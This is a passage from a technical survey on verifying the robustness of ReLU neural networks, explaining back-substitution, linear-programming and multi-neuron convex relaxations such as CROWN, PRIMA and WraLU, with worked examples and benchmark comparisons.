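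The last step evaluates the support function of the input set. For a box, the zonotope formula gives the value at the centre plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. If the total change is limited to ε instead, the largest absolute value replaces the sum, so this analysis handles the cross-polytope of images without difficulty.

The function x1 + 2 gives more information than its maximum, because the property y1 + y2 ≤ 2.5 holds wherever x1 + 2 ≤ 2.5, that is, wherever x1 ≤ 0.5. Back-substitution has thus pulled one inequality on the outputs back to the input square and proved the property on three quarters of it. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) interpret back-substitution as Fourier–Motzkin elimination. Each variable has only one upper and one lower bound, so each elimination replaces one inequality with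 another, and the number of inequalities never grows.

Pulling back the whole property at once can prove it when separate bounds on the scores cannot. In the example of Singh and colleagues, the small network continues with the neurons v1 = max(0, y1 + y2) and v2 = max(0, y1 − y2), and its final scores are v1 + v2 + 1 and v2. DeepPoly bounds the first score between 1 and 5.5 and the second between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which score is larger. The difference between the scores is v1 + 1, and back-substitution bounds it between 1 and 4, so the first score is always larger.

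Choosing the slope by area does not always give the best bound. For y1 − y2, the slope λ matters because y2 has a negative coefficient:

y1 − y2 ≤ z1/2 + 1 − λz2 = (1/2 − λ)x1 + (1/2 + λ)x2 + 1.

DeepPoly's λ = 0 gives a bound of 2, which is exact, and CROWN's λ = 1 gives 3, although both choices enclose the same area.

For one neuron, back-substitution takes time proportional to n²L, where n is the largest number of neurons in a layer and L is the number of layers. Every neuron needs its own bounds, because these bounds determine the lines that later layers use, so the whole network takes time proportional to n³L². For an ACAS Xu network, this comes to about three million multiplications, all in matrix products, which graphics processors compute quickly.

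Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, which uses the same slope for both lines, as DeepZ does. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN proved robustness to changes 26% larger on average than Fast-Lin did, but took 16.7 seconds per image instead of 9.0. The adaptive slope accounts for most of the improvement.

### The linear program over all layers

Back-substitution must choose one lower bound for each neuron in advance, but a linear program can use both. It keeps the inputs and the values of all neurons as variables, and its constraints are the affine equations and the inequalities that define the triangles. The approximate star method solves the same program in a different form.

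For y1 − y2, the linear program finds the exact bound of 2 without requiring a choice of slope. Linear programming duality explains why. The solver's multipliers for y2 ≥ 0 and y2 ≥ z2 combine the two inequalities into a weighted average, which is a lower bound on y2 with some slope λ. If the ranges of the neurons are fixed, the optimum of the program equals the best bound that back-substitution can reach with any choice of slopes. Later versions of CROWN therefore improve the slopes with gradient descent instead of calling a solver.

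For y1 + y2, the linear program still gives 3, because only the upper lines matter and both methods have the same ones. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Hadi Salman and colleagues found that even the best layer-by-layer relaxation of this kind left loose bounds in all the cases they considered. They add that this looseness matters less for networks trained to be easy to verify, for which even interval bounds can be enough.

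The method is slow mainly because, as with star sets, finding each neuron's range requires solving two more linear programs. It also has to process the layers one at a time. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues needed 2,825 seconds per image with linear programs and 5.6 seconds with DeepPoly. Of the first 1,000 test images, the linear programs verified 307 and DeepPoly verified 259.

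### Splits as multipliers

Branch and bound adds a sign condition for one neuron in each case, which in a star set becomes a new row of constraints. In *Beta-CROWN* (2021), Shiqi Wang and colleagues add it to the back-substitution instead. Suppose that we want an upper bound on f in the case z1 ≥ 0. For any multiplier β ≥ 0, we have

f ≤ f + βz1

throughout this case, so any upper bound on f + βz1 over the original input box is also a bound on f in the case. In practice, the method adds β to the coefficient of z1 when back-substitution reaches that neuron. For z1 ≤ 0 it subtracts β instead. It never builds the polyhedron that the split creates. Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so the search for good multipliers can stop at any time.

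In the small network, the first split is on z1. If z1 ≤ 0, then y1 = 0, and the sum is at most

z2/2 + 1 = (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2.

This case is finished. If z1 ≥ 0, then y1 = z1, but the bound on the sum is still 3, so we must also split on z2. The table shows the three resulting cases.

| Case | Bound on y1 + y2 | Largest value on the square |
|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 2x1 | 2 |
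| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |

This proves the limit of 2.5 with three cases instead of the four that exact star sets needed. The multipliers can all be 0 in this proof, but other bounds need nonzero multipliers, such as the lower bound on y1 in the case z1 ≥ 0. In that case y1 = x1 + x2, which has a minimum of −2 over the whole square. Subtracting βz1 with β = 1 leaves 0, the correct lower bound.

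The multipliers also reveal cases that contain no inputs. For the two neurons with inputs x1 and x1 − 0.5 from the discussion of star sets, the case with the first inactive and the second active requires x1 ≤ 0 and x1 ≥ 0.5. With the same multiplier β for both conditions, any function f becomes

f − βx1 + β(x1 − 0.5) = f − 0.5β.

As β grows, the upper bound falls without limit, so it eventually drops below the threshold the property requires and the verifier can close the case. The equal multipliers are the Farkas weights of the contradiction. In deeper layers, a sign condition constrains the inputs only through relaxed bounds, so the verifier may not detect that a case is empty until further splits tighten these bounds.

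### Inequalities on demand

The triangle treats a neuron's input z as a single number between l and u. But z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, each of which has its own range. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues describe the smallest convex set that takes these ranges into account. For y1 = max(0, x1 + x2) on the square, the triangle's upper bound is (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, while the tightest relaxation has two upper bounds:

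y1 ≤ 1 + x1 and y1 ≤ 1 + x2.

Their average is the triangle's bound. At the input (1, −1), the triangle allows y1 = 1, but the second new inequality forces the correct value of 0. For the other neuron, the bounds are y2 ≤ 1 + x1 and y2 ≤ 1 − x2. Therefore

y1 + y2 ≤ (1 + x2) + (1 − x2) = 2,

which is exact and requires no split.

A neuron with d inputs can need up to ⌈d/2⌉ · C(d, ⌈d/2⌉) upper bounds, where ⌈d/2⌉ is d/2 rounded up. For d = 20 that is 1,847,560. A verifier can find the tightest one at any given point x without listing them all. It starts with every input at the end of its range that makes z largest. It then moves inputs to the other end one at a time, starting with those whose values in x are closest to that end, and stops when the next move would make z negative. The inputs moved so far, together with the one that would make z negative, determine the inequality. Sorting the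 inputs takes time proportional to d log d, and a more careful selection takes linear time. By a general theorem about linear programs, being able to find the tightest bound this fast means that a verifier can optimise over the full relaxation in polynomial time.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this. OptC2V solves the linear program with triangles, then adds the most violated inequality for each neuron and solves again, for three rounds. FastC2V starts with back-substitution, computes every neuron's value at the resulting solution, and replaces each upper line that is too loose there. In the small network, the bound of 3 occurs at (1, 0) with y1 = y2 = 1.5. The new inequalities at that point are y1 ≤ 1 + x2 and y2 ≤ 1 − x2, and the next back-substitution gives 2. Starting from the corner (1, 1), where the bound is also 3, FastC2V takes two rounds to reach 2.

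The table gives the number of images verified out of the first 1,000 and the average time per image. The convolutional network was trained with DiffAI.

| Method | Nine layers of 200 | Seconds | Large convolutional | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 259 | 5.6 | 652 | 7.4 |
| FastC2V | 392 | 57.2 | 691 | 16.3 |
| Linear program with triangles | 307 | 2,824.7 | 743 | 24.9 |
| OptC2V | 528 | 3,450.7 | 771 | 102.0 |
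| No attack found | 911 | | 831 | |

FastC2V verified more images than the linear program with triangles on six of the seven networks in the experiment, all but the convolutional one. Using one well-chosen upper line per neuron can therefore verify more images than optimizing exactly over all the triangles. On the first network, many images remained undecided even with the tightest relaxation of each neuron, as the large gap to the last row shows.

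Extra variables can replace the exponentially long list of inequalities. A neuron's tightest relaxation is the convex hull of an active and an inactive part, so for a neuron with d inputs, the formula for the hull of two polytopes describes it with d + 1 extra variables and about 4d inequalities. A layer of 200 neurons with 200 inputs each would need 40,200 extra variables. Ross Anderson and others earlier found an equally tight description with one extra variable per neuron, but it has exponentially many inequalities. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues note that it is unclear how to use the extra variables in back-substitution.

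Later verifiers add cutting planes, which are inequalities that also connect different neurons, and give each one a multiplier, as β-CROWN does with splits. GCP-CROWN takes these inequalities from a mixed-integer solver, and BICCOS derives them from cases that branch and bound has already settled. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) compares the methods on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network for which at most 53% of the images could be verified. β-CROWN verified 42% of the images in 4 seconds on average, GCP-CROWN 47.5% in 10.5 seconds, and BICCOS 48% in 9 seconds.

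### Bounds in fixed directions

Sometimes a verifier needs a description of the whole output set, for example as the starting set for another analysis. It can choose a list of directions in advance, called a template, and bound the outputs in each direction with one back-substitution. The time grows in proportion to the number of directions, and the result is an ordinary constraint description. In the small network, the five directions y1, −y1, y2, −y2 and y1 + y2 give

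0 ≤ y1 ≤ 2, 0 ≤ y2 ≤ 2, y1 + y2 ≤ 3,

the same pentagon that the approximate star set produced. The difficulty is choosing the directions. A box around 50 neurons needs only 100, but adding the sums and differences of every pair brings the total to 5,000, and relationships among three or more neurons need still more.

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) uses templates for systems in which a network controls a machine. At each time step, it bounds the next state in each fixed direction and uses the resulting polytope as the set of states for the following step. CROWN provides linear bounds on the control in terms of the current state, and the signs of the coefficients determine whether the upper or lower bound is used.

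Keeping this relationship between state and control makes the bounds much tighter. Suppose the next state is x + u and the controller always chooses u = −x, with x between −1 and 1. Bounding u separately from x gives a next state between −2 and 2, although the true value is always 0. Everett and colleagues also divide the starting set into smaller parts. With both techniques, their bounds had one fifth of the excess of those from an earlier method based on semidefinite programming, and took 1/150 of the time to compute.

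### Preimages

Inequalities pass backwards through an affine layer exactly, but the preimage of a set of outputs under a whole ReLU network can have exponentially many pieces. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PREMAP*, enclose it from both sides using back-substitution. Write an output condition as g(x) ≥ 0, and let the linear functions p and q satisfy

p(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ q(x)

on the input box. Every input with p(x) ≥ 0 then satisfies the condition, and every input that satisfies it has q(x) ≥ 0. The first inequality gives a polytope inside the preimage, and the second gives one around it. Each condition on the outputs adds one inequality to each polytope.

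For the limit of 2.5 in the small network, the inner polytope is the part of the square with x1 ≤ 0.5, although the true preimage is the whole square. PREMAP closes such gaps by splitting the box or fixing the sign of a neuron, then taking the union of the polytopes from the parts. It samples points to estimate which part's polytope misses the most volume, and splits that part next. Bad estimates can slow the search but don't affect soundness.

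For example, one network assigns a car to one of four parking lots, which occupy the quarters of the square [0, 2] × [0, 2]. The true preimage of the first lot is [0, 1] × [0, 1]. Before any splits, the outer polytope extends about 0.2 beyond this region on two sides.

Unlike ordinary verification, the inner polytopes can show that the property holds for at least a certain fraction of the inputs. If they fill 90% of the input set, the property holds for at least 90% of the inputs, even if it fails for some of the others. The outer polytopes cannot prove this, since they may include inputs that violate the property.

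### Cutting the input domain

When a proof fails, the inequalities from back-substitution still show which inputs to examine next. In the small network, they leave only the strip x1 ≥ 0.5 to examine. A second back-substitution on that strip gives a bound of 2.4, the same as the refined zonotope.

Zhou and colleagues build this step into α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that improves both the slopes α and the multipliers β. They use two kinds of inequalities on the inputs: those from the property, as in this example, and those from the signs of split neurons. Their "relaxed clipping" shrinks the input box to the smallest box that still contains every input satisfying a given inequality. For a · x + c ≤ 0 with ai > 0, the new upper limit on xi is

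(−c − the smallest value of the other terms ajxj) / ai,

if this is lower than the old one. The formula needs no solver. Afterwards, the tool evaluates the linear bounds it has already stored on the smaller box. In one network this took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for a new back-substitution through all layers.

A box cannot represent a diagonal cut, however. The condition x1 + x2 ≤ 0 excludes half of the square, but the smallest box around the other half is the whole square again. "Complete clipping" keeps the inequality and uses it to tighten the neurons' ranges directly. To bound x1 + x2/2 under this condition, it subtracts β(x1 + x2), which leaves a largest value of

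|1 − β| + |1/2 − β|

on the square. Without the condition (β = 0), the bound is 1.5. With any β between 1/2 and 1 it is 0.5, the exact maximum. The slope of this function changes only where a coefficient becomes zero, so sorting these points is enough to find the best β. With several inequalities, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. One round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor. The commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy, even when limited to ten iterations.

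If the smallest value of a · x + c on the box is positive, no input in the box satisfies a · x + c ≤ 0, so the case needs no further analysis.

The table shows the number of cases (in millions) and the total time on three benchmarks: ACAS Xu, stable controllers (lsnc), and networks used inside computer systems (nn4sys). The relaxed version clips after each split, so it can use the inequality on both halves of the box.

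| Method | ACAS Xu | Seconds | lsnc | Seconds | nn4sys | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 7.15 | 281 | 142.3 | 115 | 4.44 | 1,581 |
| Relaxed clipping | 2.56 | 150 | 66.4 | 98 | 2.30 | 1,166 |
| Complete clipping | 1.53 | 169 | 5.3 | 84 | 2.14 | 2,846 |

Complete clipping always produced the fewest cases, but it was the fastest method only on the controllers. On nn4sys it took longer than no clipping. Its advantage is clearest on very hard problems. On the largest of three further control tasks, a quadrotor, it finished in about 29 hours, while the other two methods exceeded the three-day limit.

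Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, divide the input set with diagonal cuts. Their tool, DCut, picks an unstable neuron and cuts along the hyperplanes where the neuron's linear lower and upper bounds equal zero. This gives up to three parts: one where the neuron is certainly active, one where it is certainly inactive, and one where its sign is still unknown. DCut then rotates the coordinates so that the cut is parallel to an axis, and encloses each part in a box in the new coordinates. It finds each box by solving linear programs whose only variables are the network's inputs.

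Their example is a network that computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 as

max(0, x1) + max(0, x2 − x1).

The network's output never exceeds 1. Hjort and Rezine show that repeatedly halving the range of x1 near 1 always leaves an upper bound above 1, because the second neuron remains unstable. A single split along x1 = x2 fixes the sign of that neuron's input on each side and proves that the output is at most 1.

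In 93.5% of the ACAS Xu tests, DCut needed fewer cases than ReluVal, which splits only along the axes. In one test, it needed 64 cases instead of 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.6% of the tests, because solving linear programs for every cut usually took longer than analysing the extra cases. ReluVal dates from 2018, and Hjort and Rezine did not compare DCut with α,β-CROWN.

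## Joint inequalities for small groups of neurons

Approximate star sets, back-substitution and the linear program over all layers each relax every ReLU separately, so in the small network they bound y1 + y2 by 3, although the true maximum is 2. The upper edge of the second neuron's triangle runs from (z2, y2) = (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so the triangle allows y2 = 1 at z2 = 0. But z2 can reach −2 or 2 only when z1 = 0. When z1 = 2, y1 is 2 and z2 must be 0, so the true value of y2 is 0. The triangle still allows y2 = 1 there, which gives a sum of 3.

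A multi-neuron relaxation avoids this by enclosing the inputs and outputs of several neurons in one convex set. The resulting inequalities relate the neurons to each other and also relate each neuron's output to its input.

### Deriving a joint inequality

For a single ReLU, y = (z + |z|)/2. The diamond satisfies |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, so

y1 + y2 = (z1 + z2)/2 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1.

Since z1 + z2 = 2x1, the joint inequality gives y1 + y2 ≤ 1 + x1 ≤ 2. This bound is exact and proves the limit of 2.5 without any split. Adding the upper edges of the two triangles gives only y1 + y2 ≤ 2 + x1 ≤ 3.

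Other groups of neurons have no such shortcut, and finding their joint inequalities takes both descriptions. The group's inputs arrive as inequalities, because a verifier obtains them by bounding linear functions, and inequalities also make it easy to cut the set by the signs of z1 and z2. Joining the pieces requires their vertices. For the diamond, these are the points (z1, z2, y1, y2) =

(2, 0, 2, 0), (0, 2, 0, 2), (−2, 0, 0, 0), (0, −2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 0).

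The result must be converted back to inequalities for use in the linear program. Five points in general position in four dimensions form a simplex, which has five facets. Four of them are the familiar y1 ≥ 0, y1 ≥ z1, y2 ≥ 0 and y2 ≥ z2. The fifth is the joint inequality, which is tight at all five points except the origin. The simplex has volume 2/3. The two triangles, even combined with the inequalities of the diamond, enclose a volume of 10/3, five times as much.

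### k-ReLU

Singh and colleagues turned this into a general method in 2019. Their k-ReLU framework works as follows:

1. Sort the unstable neurons of a layer by the area of their triangles and divide them into groups of k.
2. For each group, use DeepPoly to bound every sum of the inputs with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. These 3^k − 1 bounds define a polytope around the group's possible inputs.
3. Cut this polytope into 2^k regions by the signs of the inputs, and set each output to z or 0 in each region.
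4. Compute the vertices of all the regions and then the inequalities of their convex hull, which has 2k dimensions.
5. Add these inequalities to the linear program.

The sums in the second step are essential. With only a separate range for each neuron, the group's inputs would form a box, and the joint hull would be no smaller than the product of the triangles.

A joint inequality also tightens bounds on functions other than the one it describes. In the example by Singh and colleagues, the next layer computes y1 + 2y2, and the property requires this to be at most 4. The triangles give 5. Using the joint inequality for y1 + y2 and the triangle for the remaining y2 gives

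y1 + 2y2 ≤ (1 + x1) + (1 + (x1 − x2)/2) ≤ 4.

The time needed to compute a hull grows quickly with the size of the group. A group of three neurons has eight regions in six dimensions, and a group of five has 32 regions in ten dimensions. Singh and colleagues therefore handle a group of five by computing the hull for each of its ten subsets of three neurons and using all the resulting inequalities together.

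On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, groups of two shrank the volume of the box around the outputs by seven orders of magnitude compared with triangles, and groups of three shrank it by nine. Because the box has ten dimensions, one for each digit, its sides became only about five and eight times shorter on average. The verifier kPoly proved robustness for 506 of the first 1,000 images on this network and took 464 seconds per image, while DeepPoly proved it for 259 and took 0.9 seconds per image.

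The gains were much smaller on networks trained to be robust, with 736 images instead of 711 on a large convolutional MNIST network and 245 instead of 243 on a residual CIFAR-10 network. The review summary published by NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, calls the gain on robust models marginal and criticizes the paper because most of the tested networks were not robust.

### PRIMA: many overlapping groups

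If the groups do not overlap, a layer of 100 unstable neurons has only 33 groups of three, and most pairs of neurons never appear together. Müller and colleagues designed PRIMA to use many more groups. PRIMA sorts the neurons by the size of their relaxations, divides them into sets of, say, 100, and chooses groups of three within each set so that any two groups share at most one neuron. Each pair of neurons can then appear in only one group, so a set of 100 has at most 1,650 groups, out of 161,700 possible groups of three.

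The exact choice of groups matters less than their number. With a tenth of its usual number of groups, PRIMA achieved 37% of its usual improvement in the bound. With the usual number of groups chosen at random, it achieved about 90% of that improvement, and with twice as many random groups it achieved all of it.

PRIMA can afford so many groups because it computes each hull approximately. It uses the same 3^k − 1 directions as k-ReLU to enclose a group's inputs, but it adds the outputs one at a time. Müller and colleagues call this the split–bound–lift method. On the diamond, it first cuts the set by the signs of z1 and z2. In the left half, where z1 ≤ 0, it adds the coordinate y2 to both pieces, sets it to z2 on the upper piece and to 0 on the lower one, and joins them in three dimensions. This gives

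y2 ≥ 0, y2 ≥ z2, y2 ≤ 1 + (z1 + z2)/2.

The right half gives the same lower bounds and

y2 ≤ 1 + (z2 − z1)/2.

The method then adds y1, which is 0 on the left and z1 on the right. With these values, the upper bound on each half becomes y1 + y2 ≤ 1 + (z1 + z2)/2, so the final join, in four dimensions, preserves this inequality. For three neurons, the method needs four joins in four dimensions, two in five and one in six, whereas k-ReLU works in six dimensions throughout.

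### The partial double description

For each join, PRIMA uses polarity, which turns the convex hull of two sets into the intersection of their polars. Instead of adding inequalities one at a time, as the standard double description method does, Müller and colleagues keep a partial double description: an exact list of inequalities, paired with a list of points that all lie inside the set but may not include every vertex. To intersect two polars P and Q, the method adds all the inequalities at once:

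1. Test each listed point of P against the inequalities of Q, and keep the points that satisfy all of them.
2. From each point that satisfies them strictly, draw a line to each point that violates at least one. Record where the line first meets a boundary of Q.
3. Repeat both steps with P and Q exchanged, and combine the two lists.
4. Delete a point if all the inequalities that are tight at it are also tight at another listed point.

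Each remaining point becomes an inequality of the hull.

Take the rectangles |x1| ≤ 2, |x2| ≤ 1 and |x1| ≤ 1, |x2| ≤ 2. Their convex hull is the octagon

|x1| ≤ 2, |x2| ≤ 2, |x1| + |x2| ≤ 3.

The polar of the wide rectangle has the corners (±1/2, 0) and (0, ±1). The polar of the tall one is |w1| + 2|w2| ≤ 1, which contains (1/2, 0) but not (0, 1). The line from (1/2, 0) to (0, 1) leaves the tall rectangle's polar at (1/3, 1/3), which corresponds to the inequality x1 + x2 ≤ 3. The first pass therefore finds |x1| ≤ 2 and |x1| + |x2| ≤ 3. It misses |x2| ≤ 2, so the resulting set extends up to (0, 3). The second pass starts from the corners of the other polar and finds |x2| ≤ 2.

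A point w lies in the polar of a set exactly when w · x ≤ 1 for every x in the set. Every point in the polar therefore gives a valid inequality for the hull, even if it is not a vertex. Leaving out a vertex of the polar drops an inequality, which makes the computed hull larger, so an inner approximation of the polar gives a sound outer approximation of the hull. The recorded crossing points are safe because each lies between two points of P, so it is in P, and no inequality of Q fails before the first crossing.

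Müller and colleagues prove that the result is exact in up to three dimensions. The proof covers the first join for a group of two neurons but none of the joins for a group of three, so accuracy for the larger groups has to be measured experimentally.

For two polytopes in d dimensions with at most v vertices and h inequalities each, the running time is at most proportional to

v · h⁴ + h² log(h²),

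whatever the dimension. The best exact algorithm takes time proportional to v log v + v^⌊d/2⌋, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. In six dimensions this is only v³, so the formulas alone do not explain why PRIMA is faster on groups of three. The measurements are more informative. On about 360 such groups from one MNIST image, PRIMA's method was about 200 times as fast as computing the hull exactly. It produced 44 inequalities per group on average instead of 156, and the enclosed volume was only about 5% larger. Triangles gave four times the exact volume.

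Fewer inequalities also make the linear programs faster to solve. On 100 images and a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, the verifier succeeded on 28 images with either kind of hull, but took 133 seconds per image with exact hulls and 15.5 with approximate ones. When it also used linear programs to tighten the range of each neuron, it verified 55 images with approximate hulls and 52 with exact ones. The approximate hulls did better, although they are looser, because fewer of these programs ran out of time.

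### What PRIMA verified

The table shows results from the version of the paper published in 2022, for the first 1,000 test images. Times are average seconds per image. The times for OptC2V, which adds the most violated inequalities for single neurons, come from its own paper because its code was not available.

| Network | kPoly | Seconds | OptC2V | Seconds | PRIMA | Seconds | No attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
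| MNIST, 5 hidden layers of 100 | 441 | 307 | 429 | 137 | 510 | 159 | 842 |
| MNIST, 8 hidden layers of 200 | 506 | 464 | 528 | 3,451 | 612 | 395 | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 347 | 477 | 436 | 55 | 640 | 51 | 733 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, trained with DiffAI | 736 | 40 | 771 | 102 | 775 | 5.5 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, trained against attacks | 399 | 86 | 398 | 105 | 458 | 16 | 481 |

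On the small convolutional MNIST network, PRIMA verified 204 more of the 1,000 images than OptC2V. The abstract's figure of "up to 20%" more images verified for ReLU networks refers to this result.

Joint inequalities account for only part of these results. Of the first 100 images for the first network in the table, triangles alone verified 21, and adding joint inequalities raised this to 28. Using linear programs to tighten the neurons' ranges, without joint inequalities, verified 27. Combining the two verified 45, far more than their separate gains would suggest, because tighter ranges lead to tighter hulls in later layers. Adding mixed-integer programs for some of the layers raised the total to 60.

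Müller and colleagues compared PRIMA with β-CROWN, which ran entirely on a GPU, on two CIFAR-10 networks. On the smaller network, PRIMA verified 57 of 100 images in a quarter of the time β-CROWN took to verify 43. On the larger network, PRIMA verified 43 images and β-CROWN verified 46, with PRIMA taking slightly longer. PRIMA spent most of its time solving linear programs on a CPU, so a faster hull algorithm would have saved little time.

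PRIMA also works for curved activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh. It splits each neuron's range at a chosen point, encloses the curve on each side between two lines, and joins the results as before. Computing an exact hull for three such neurons can take minutes, while PRIMA takes about 10 milliseconds. Out of 100 images, PRIMA verified 14 to 34 more than DeepPoly did.

On a network with 107,032 neurons that predicts a car's steering angle, PRIMA narrowed the average range of possible angles from 19.6 to 17.0 degrees when each pixel could change by 2/255. This took 240 seconds per picture instead of 2.4.

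### WraLU: tilting the faces of the input set

*ReLU Hull Approximation* (Ma, Li and Bai, 2024) presents a faster way to construct the upper faces of the hull. Its method, WraLU, takes the lower faces y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z directly from the ReLU. It then takes each inequality of the input polytope and tilts its boundary upwards around the edge where it meets a lower face, until the boundary touches another vertex.

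For the diamond, take the inequality 2 + z1 + z2 ≥ 0. To include y1, WraLU looks for the largest β for which

2 + z1 + z2 ≥ βy1

holds at every corner. Only the corner (2, 0) has a positive y1. It requires 4 ≥ 2β, so β = 2. Next, WraLU looks for the largest β with 2 + z1 + z2 − 2y1 ≥ βy2. The only corner with a positive y2 is (0, 2), which again gives β = 2. The result is

2 + z1 + z2 ≥ 2y1 + 2y2,

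the joint inequality from before, and finding it took two divisions.

Checking the vertices of the input polytope is enough because the ReLU is convex. Subtracting non-negative multiples of convex functions from a linear function leaves a concave function, and a concave function on a polytope is smallest at a vertex, so an inequality that holds at every vertex holds everywhere in the polytope. WraLU needs the vertex list of the input polytope only once and never finds the vertices of the pieces.

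The same argument explains what WraLU misses. It finds only upper faces in which every β is non-negative, and some hulls have others. For the triangle z1 ≥ −1, z2 ≥ −1, z1 + z2 ≤ 2, one facet of the exact hull is

3y2 ≤ 2 − z1 + 2z2 + y1,

where a larger y1 loosens the bound on y2. Without this facet, WraLU allows y1 = 0 and y2 = 2.25 at the input (0, 2), where the true value of y2 is 2. It does find the exact hull in up to three dimensions.

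Ma and colleagues compared the methods on random polytopes. The table shows averages for their smaller sets of input inequalities.

| Method | Volume relative to exact, 3 neurons | Inequalities, 3 neurons | Seconds | Inequalities, 4 neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hull | 1 | 394 | 0.38 | 38,035 | 596 |
| PRIMA's method | 4.1 | 53 | 0.0011 | 282 | 0.021 |
| WraLU | 2.1 | 39 | 0.00036 | 80 | 0.00076 |
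| Triangles | 15 | 9 | 0.00004 | 12 | 0.00003 |

For four neurons, WraLU was about 780,000 times as fast as the exact method, which the paper rounds up to 10^6. For two neurons, it was only about 5 to 7 times as fast, and PRIMA's method was faster than WraLU. WraLU outputs one inequality for each input inequality and two for each neuron. With more input inequalities, it produced 93 inequalities for three neurons, compared with 52 for PRIMA's method.

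Comparing volumes on random polytopes put PRIMA's method at a disadvantage, because the method accepts only inputs bounded in its fixed directions. Ma and colleagues therefore first had to enclose each polytope in a larger one. On the neuron groups that PRIMA processes in practice, its volumes were much closer to the exact ones.

The differences in verification are smaller. With WraLU in place of its own hull algorithm, PRIMA verified 74 of 100 images on a wide MNIST network instead of 67, and took about 90% as long. On most of the other networks, the counts differed by only a few images. On a large convolutional MNIST network with groups of four neurons, the count fell from 53 to 46, in a test where the linear programs had numerical problems.

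WraLU can also handle larger groups. On a network with 110 neurons, DeepPoly verified 44 of 100 images, PRIMA's own algorithm verified at most 65 with groups of three or four, and WraLU verified 71 with groups of five. Allowing the groups of five to overlap more increased their total number from about 31,000 to nearly 500,000, but the number of verified images fell to 49 and the time for all 100 images rose from 2 to 32 hours. Every added inequality is valid and can only tighten the relaxation, so the number of verified images probably fell because the solver could no longer solve some of the linear programs reliably.

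Ma and colleagues suggest extending the method to curved activation functions by enclosing the curve between functions made of two straight pieces and tilting faces as before. WraAct, a 2025 method, extends hull approximation to general activation functions.

### How far joint relaxations can reach

Single-neuron relaxations are limited in what they can prove, and researchers call this limit the convex barrier. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) describes k-ReLU as overcoming it. But experiments cannot determine whether larger groups of neurons would eventually make every bound exact, since one can always try a larger group.

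Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that they would not. They consider the strongest possible relaxation of one layer at a time, the convex hull of all its inputs and outputs together. In their example, the inputs range over the square −1 ≤ x1, x2 ≤ 1, and the first layer computes

u1 = max(0, −x1 − 1.5x2 − 0.5), u2 = max(0, −x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5).

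The possible values of (u1, u2) form the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), together with the segments from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and from (0, 1) to (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is at least 1 on this set. But the convex hull of the set contains (1, 1), the midpoint of (2, 0) and (0, 2), where the function is 0. No linear inequality about the first layer alone can exclude (1, 1) without also excluding a possible value, and inequalities about later layers do not constrain u1 and u2 any further. The best lower bound is therefore at most 0. Scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

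The joint inequality gave the exact bound in the small network because the first layer's outputs happen to form a convex set.

Relaxing several layers together does not remove the barrier either. Mao and colleagues allow the relaxation to take the exact hull of any fixed fraction of the layers at a time, such as 99%. They then take a bad example and insert layers between its two halves that leave all values unchanged, until no such block covers both halves. Only the hull of the whole network is always exact, and computing it is as hard as the original problem. The result also holds for sigmoid and tanh networks. Mao and colleagues checked all their proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

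Joint relaxations can still do things that single-neuron relaxations provably cannot. Maximilian Baader and colleagues, in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), studied which functions have at least one network that a relaxation bounds exactly. According to Mao and colleagues, they proved that single-neuron relaxations fail for every ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs. One such network computes

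max(x1, x2) = x2 + max(0, x1 − x2)

for inputs between 0 and 1. The triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5. If the hull also includes x2, it contains the inequality max(0, x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, and the bound becomes exactly 1. k-ReLU would not find this inequality, because it groups only unstable neurons and x2 passes through a stable one. A verifier that groups only unstable neurons can therefore miss relationships that matter.

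Mao and colleagues prove more generally that every continuous piecewise linear function can be computed by a network for which the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact bounds. Their construction adds layers that clip the output to its true range, so it doesn't help with verification, where that range is not yet known. But it shows that training could in principle produce networks that suit joint relaxations without restricting which functions the networks can compute.

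### Joint inequalities inside branch and bound

No convex relaxation is complete by itself, so a complete verifier has to combine joint inequalities with splits. Mao and colleagues compare how many cases this takes. With a single-neuron relaxation, they split until every neuron has a fixed sign. With the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation, they can stop once the set of possible values is convex after every layer, even if some neurons are still unstable. The small network needs four cases under the first rule and one under the second. The joint relaxation never needs more cases, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer than DeepPoly.

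This comparison overstates the practical advantage of joint relaxations. A verifier finishes a case once the bound proves the property, often long before every neuron is stable. It also has to spend time computing each relaxation, and the exact hull of a whole layer is far too slow to compute for networks of realistic size.

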